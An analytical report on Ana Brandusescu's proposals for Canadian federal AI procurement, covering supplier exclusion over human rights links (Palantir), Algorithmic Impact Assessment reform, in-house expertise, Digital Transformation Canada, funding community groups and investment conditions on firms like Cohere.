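The registries would show the public what the government has already bought. Brandusescu's other proposals would change which companies it buys from and who examines the software before it buys. She presented most of them to the House of Commons ethics committee in 2022, in an opening statement published by openparliament.ca, and developed several in her 2025 paper on privatization. She told the committee that the end goal for facial recognition should be a ban, so better purchasing rules are only her second choice there.

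### Excluding suppliers linked to abuses

In 2022 Brandusescu asked the government to remove companies linked to human rights abuses from the AI Source List. In the 2025 paper, she proposes a general government list of companies "directly linked to or complicit in human rights abuses", which would lead to Palantir's removal from the AI Source List. She argues that this list would bring AI regulation closer to the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, help prevent future abuses and give affected communities access to redress. The claim about redress is doubtful, because excluding Palantir would cost the company some sales but give nothing to a family separated by an ICE raid.

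The new wording is narrower than her 2022 phrase, but "directly linked" already has a meaning in this field that may not suit her proposal. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights distinguish between companies that cause an abuse, contribute to it, or have products directly linked to it through a business relationship. A company that is only directly linked should use its influence over the customer to reduce the harm, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. Brandusescu would therefore exclude companies for a link that, under the principles, is a reason to examine how they responded.

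PSPC can already bar a supplier from federal contracts. Until 2024, its Ineligibility and Suspension Policy was based mainly on a list of offences, such as bribery and fraud, and PSPC generally needed a charge or conviction to act. In May 2024, it opened an Office of Supplier Integrity and Compliance and revised the policy so that it could suspend or debar a company without a charge or conviction. In June 2025, it barred GC Strategies, a contractor on the ArriveCAN border app, for seven years, although no court had convicted the company.

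The lack of a conviction doesn't by itself protect Palantir. But GC Strategies got into trouble over its dealings with the Canadian government, whereas Palantir's critics object to its work for a foreign one. Calling that work a failure of business integrity would be a stretch unless someone showed that Palantir had broken the law or deceived a client. PSPC's Code of Conduct for Procurement also sets human rights expectations, but these mostly concern forced labour, child labour and working conditions in supply chains. They would not obviously apply to what a customer does with a supplier's product.

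Debarment would go much further than removal from the AI Source List. A debarred company cannot receive federal contracts, even where there is no competition, unless a public-interest exception applies. Debarment could therefore have blocked purchases like the special forces contracts.

Under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, a government may set only conditions of participation that are essential to ensure a supplier has the legal, financial, commercial and technical ability to do the work, and it must announce them in advance. But it may exclude a company for professional misconduct or for acts that reflect badly on its commercial integrity, "where there is supporting evidence". It can also invoke exceptions for national security and public morals.

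Nobody has properly tested whether a rights-based exclusion would survive a challenge. The closest case is a 1996 Massachusetts law that penalized companies bidding for state contracts if they did business with Burma. The European Union and Japan complained to the World Trade Organization, but the case lapsed without a ruling, and in 2000 the US Supreme Court struck down the law on constitutional grounds. Canada would be in a better position if it judged each company's own conduct instead of penalizing every company with a particular client.

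Her proposal would probably be easiest to defend as a new criterion in the next Invitation to Qualify (ITQ). PSPC could reject any applicant that gave no credible answer when asked about its most contested work. This would comply with the submission-only rule, and PSPC would have announced the criterion in advance. Procurement officers would still have to decide what counts as a credible answer, and they might be lenient with a company that Defence wants to keep.

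The ethics committee did not take up this proposal in its 2022 report on facial recognition. PSPC has not removed Palantir, and the government has not created the wider list.

### Opening up the AIA

When Brandusescu testified in 2022, departments had published only three Algorithmic Impact Assessments (AIAs). She pointed out that companies were the only parties outside government that departments had consulted on them.

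Companies can explain how their software works, but they are poorly placed to explain how it affects the people subject to its recommendations. If the department buying the fishing-permit software consults only the vendor, it may learn that the software makes the right recommendation 95 percent of the time, but not that the errors fall mostly on small operators with incomplete paperwork, who can't afford to miss a season while they appeal. A short consultation with fishing associations would probably reveal this.

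She also wanted the privacy commissioner and the Treasury Board to write more specific requirements for ongoing monitoring and reporting, so that the public would know if a system's use or effects had changed since the original assessment. Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Procurement Checklists*, found the same weakness. They studied the Directive on Automated Decision-Making and a World Economic Forum checklist, and discussed them with officials who had seen them used in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. Both documents recommend monitoring after purchase, but neither prescribes a process, measures or a schedule, so a department can promise to monitor a system without deciding who will check what, or when.

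Software needs checking when there is a change in who it is used on, not only when the vendor updates it. Zick and colleagues give the example of a tumour-detection tool when a health authority lowers the age for cancer screening. The tool then receives scans of younger patients, which may differ from the scans it was trained on, so its accuracy may change even though its code hasn't.

A fixed schedule for reviews would help. At the same 2022 hearing, the law professor Kristen Thomasen described the Toronto police board's policy of reviewing its AI technologies every year. She thought that even a year between reviews was ideally too long, but accepted that they take time and resources, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

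The committee adopted almost all of this part of Brandusescu's proposals. It recommended that the government strengthen the Directive to ensure that civil society groups take part in AIAs, and impose more specific requirements for ongoing monitoring. TBS was already reviewing the Directive. Its consultation paper, *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, covered periodic review, peer review, the clients affected by systems and the timing of AIA publication.

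The government then did part of what she wanted. In April 2023 it extended the Directive to internal services and required departments to publish the AIA and peer review findings before launching a system, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Existing systems had until June 24, 2026 to comply with the Directive, according to *SCITUS* (2026). Publishing before launch lets outsiders object while a department can still change its plans, but they would be responding to a finished assessment, and the department may already have signed the contract.

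### Are departments complying?

Compliance with the AIA started slowly. Soon after TBS introduced it, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* relayed a Globe and Mail report that only the Treasury Board itself had made a submission, and only one. By August 2024, 22 assessments had been published, and the World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group, judged that their quality had improved. Its *AI Governance on the Ground* credits part of the improvement to departments that used staff from several disciplines. This is some evidence against a purely pessimistic reading of the AIA, and against judging it by the three assessments that Brandusescu discussed in 2022.

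However, nearly half of the published assessments came from the immigration department, so that department has much of the experience. It's also hard to say how many assessments there should be. The Federal AI Register lists more than 400 systems, but many of them neither make nor support an administrative decision. *Design versus reality* (2025), Brandusescu's later study with the McGill geographer Renée Sieber, examines the gap between the AIA's requirements and departments' practice.

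In her 2025 privatization paper she asks for two bigger changes. The first is to turn the Directive into law. The Treasury Board can currently weaken it without a vote in Parliament, so a law seems sensible if the aim is to make the Directive last. The second is to make AIAs mandatory for all companies operating in Canada. That would need a different questionnaire, because the AIA scores one use of one system. A company might sell the same language model to one client for summarizing meetings and to another for sorting refugee claims, and no single score would describe both uses.

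The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a broad AI law, died in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session. In *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) argue that much of the bill was tied to economic development and that the government's missed opportunities delayed it until it died. The bill would not have fixed federal purchasing even if it had passed, because it exempted federal institutions.

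### Expertise inside government

Brandusescu told the committee that without more in-house AI expertise "we cannot be certain agencies even know what they are buying". She gave the example of facial recognition hidden inside a larger software package.

Zick and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They asked a Harvard research lab to find ways to obey the World Economic Forum checklist while defeating its purpose, and most of the tricks relied on reading a requirement narrowly. For example, a vendor might show that its software for predicting reoffending is equally accurate for Black and white people. A procurement officer could reasonably take that as proof of fairness, but an expert would ask about the kind of error, because the software might wrongly rate Black people as high risk and white people as low risk while having the same overall error rate for both groups. The researchers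 warn that without experts, an assessment may depend on whether the vendor's answer is plausible. PSPC's ethics test for the AI Source List had much the same weakness.

One official told them about a welfare case-management system that escaped scrutiny because the buyers did not set out to buy AI, even though an AI component set the order in which caseworkers saw claims. More paperwork would not have caught it, since nobody had thought to start the AI paperwork, but someone who understood the product might have.

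Hiring experts does not guarantee that departments will consult them, though. Officials in specialist units said it was hard to persuade agencies to ask for help, even when governments were buying only a few AI systems a year. The units relied on outreach to do this, but Zick and colleagues doubted that the approach would scale.

### Digital Transformation Canada

Brandusescu also complained that PSPC "really hold a lot of cards" but rarely took part in discussions of AI policy. Digital Transformation Canada, which the government launched on September 3, 2026, could change that. It combines Shared Services Canada, the federal IT department, with the Canadian Digital Service and selected functions of TBS and PSPC, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches Digital Transformation Canada* (2026). It reports to the minister responsible for procurement. Some of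 the people who write digital policy will therefore work in the same organization as some of those who buy technology.

But the announcement does not identify the "selected functions", so it is unclear who will manage the AI Source List and the Directive. The bill to create the agency had passed only first reading at the end of November, as Morrison (2026) reported in *'Digital transformation' office to make federal sites more user-friendly*. The 2026 budget set aside about $1 billion over five years for IT projects to improve services and productivity.

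The government plans to bring in private-sector specialists on short assignments, partly to build the public service's own ability to evaluate and buy new technology. Brandusescu has asked for expertise, but she may not like this way of providing it, because her doctoral subject is privatization and the specialists would come from the industry whose products they help to assess. They might still be better than nobody, particularly if they train permanent staff before leaving. The government will need such staff because the public service is on pace to shrink by 10 percent by 2029, according to Pringle (2026) in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*.

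The choice of chief executive raises a similar question. Patrick Pichette, a former Google chief financial officer, led investments in Cohere as a partner at the venture capital firm Inovia (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa taps Patrick Pichette to lead new digital transformation agency*). Cohere is on the AI Source List, and one of the new agency's tasks is to get the government to buy more from Canadian technology firms. Clear rules on recusal are therefore important, although none of this shows that Pichette would favour Cohere.

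Sean Boots worked at the Canadian Digital Service, which began with high hopes of changing how government delivered digital services. "It didn't work out that way," Boots (2026) wrote in *I hoped the system would have had more capacity for institutional reform*, and asked whether the new agency would be different.

### Paying for participation

Brandusescu wants the privacy commissioner and the Treasury Board to fund and listen to civil society and community groups, including those that work on social issues in general, not only technology. A tenants' association or a refugee clinic may see the effects of a government system long before a digital rights organization does. In her answers to MPs, she argued that governments pay to develop and deploy technology but spend very little to address the harm it causes.

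Funding matters because community groups have to take the hours they spend on consultation from their other work, while vendors can charge those hours to their sales budgets. But a group that depends on the Treasury Board for money may hesitate to criticize it, and officials would have to choose which groups to fund. Multi-year grants from an independent body would make groups less hesitant, but someone would still have to choose who gets them. Brandusescu doesn't say how she would handle either problem.

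The committee recommended more spending on public education about privacy and on research into how AI affects different demographics. This recommendation overlaps with her request but does not include paying groups to review a purchase.

The government has since consulted widely on its national AI strategy. It received more than 11,000 submissions and heard from Indigenous leaders, labour organizations and others, according to *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, June 2026). They commented on national policy, not on whether a particular department should buy a particular system. The strategy's funding for non-profits is mainly for teaching people to use AI, such as $30 million for digital skills training in schools.

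### From suppliers to partners and investments

In the 2025 privatization paper, Brandusescu widens the argument from companies that sell to the government to companies it invests in and those companies' partners. Her main example is Cohere, a Toronto company that makes large language models. In December 2024 the government announced a $240 million investment in Cohere. That same month, news emerged that Cohere was working with Palantir, whose customers could use Cohere's models through Palantir's Foundry software platform. She finds it worrying that the government sets no limits on the partnerships of companies it supports.

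This is a gap in her earlier proposal. Even if PSPC removed Palantir from the AI Source List, public money could still help improve a product that Palantir offers its customers. But a rule excluding suppliers because of their partners would be very hard to limit. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have all worked with Palantir, so a strict version could remove much of the list's top band.

Conditions on investment are more workable. A government that puts $240 million into a company can negotiate the terms, and it has no duty to fund anyone. It could require Cohere to report sensitive partnerships or to forbid certain uses of its models. The main risk is that the company would refuse and raise the money elsewhere.

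She also wants conditions to protect against foreign takeovers. Element AI received heavy public funding before ServiceNow, an American company, bought it for $230 million. Her concern here is partly about who owns publicly funded technology, which is closer to the government's current worries.

The paper also covers subjects further from procurement, such as content moderators in Kenya who worked for Sama, a contractor to Meta, and had to view traumatic material for very low pay. Federal purchasing rules might cover labour conditions like these more easily than Palantir's work for ICE, since PSPC's code already covers how suppliers treat workers. Brandusescu also calls for independent oversight of companies' ethical frameworks, which would address the government's failure to test Palantir's answers in 2018.

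### Do the new purchasing policies include a rights test?

The government's purchasing aims in 2026 are mostly economic. In the national strategy, it promises to act as an "anchor customer" for Canadian AI companies, giving them revenue and a reference they can show foreign buyers. It also plans a $500 million fund that could take equity stakes in Canadian firms. The Buy Canadian Policy also favours domestic suppliers.

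The Small Business Procurement Program, an extension of that policy, will simplify bidding and create a recognition scheme for "trusted Canadian small businesses", according to *Feds revamp procurement rules* (Riehl, 2026). "Trusted" seems to mean that a company has sold to the government before.

Neither the strategy nor the Buy Canadian Policy adds a human rights test for suppliers. In the strategy, the government promises that the AI it buys will meet high standards of transparency, privacy and accountability, and that humans will oversee meaningful decisions. It also plans a certification program to help Canadians identify trustworthy AI products. But these standards apply to the product and its use in Canada, so a company's software could meet all of them while the company sold a different product to an abusive police force abroad.

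Brandusescu's criteria and the government's could both count against an American company such as Palantir, though for different reasons. But the government's preference for domestic suppliers would favour a Canadian company with an abusive foreign client over a foreign company with a clean record, while Brandusescu's criteria would favour the foreign company.

Even Palantir's case depends on how officials decide which companies are Canadian. Its federal contracts are with a Canadian subsidiary, and PSPC has told Parliament that two Maryland-based companies were located in Ottawa.
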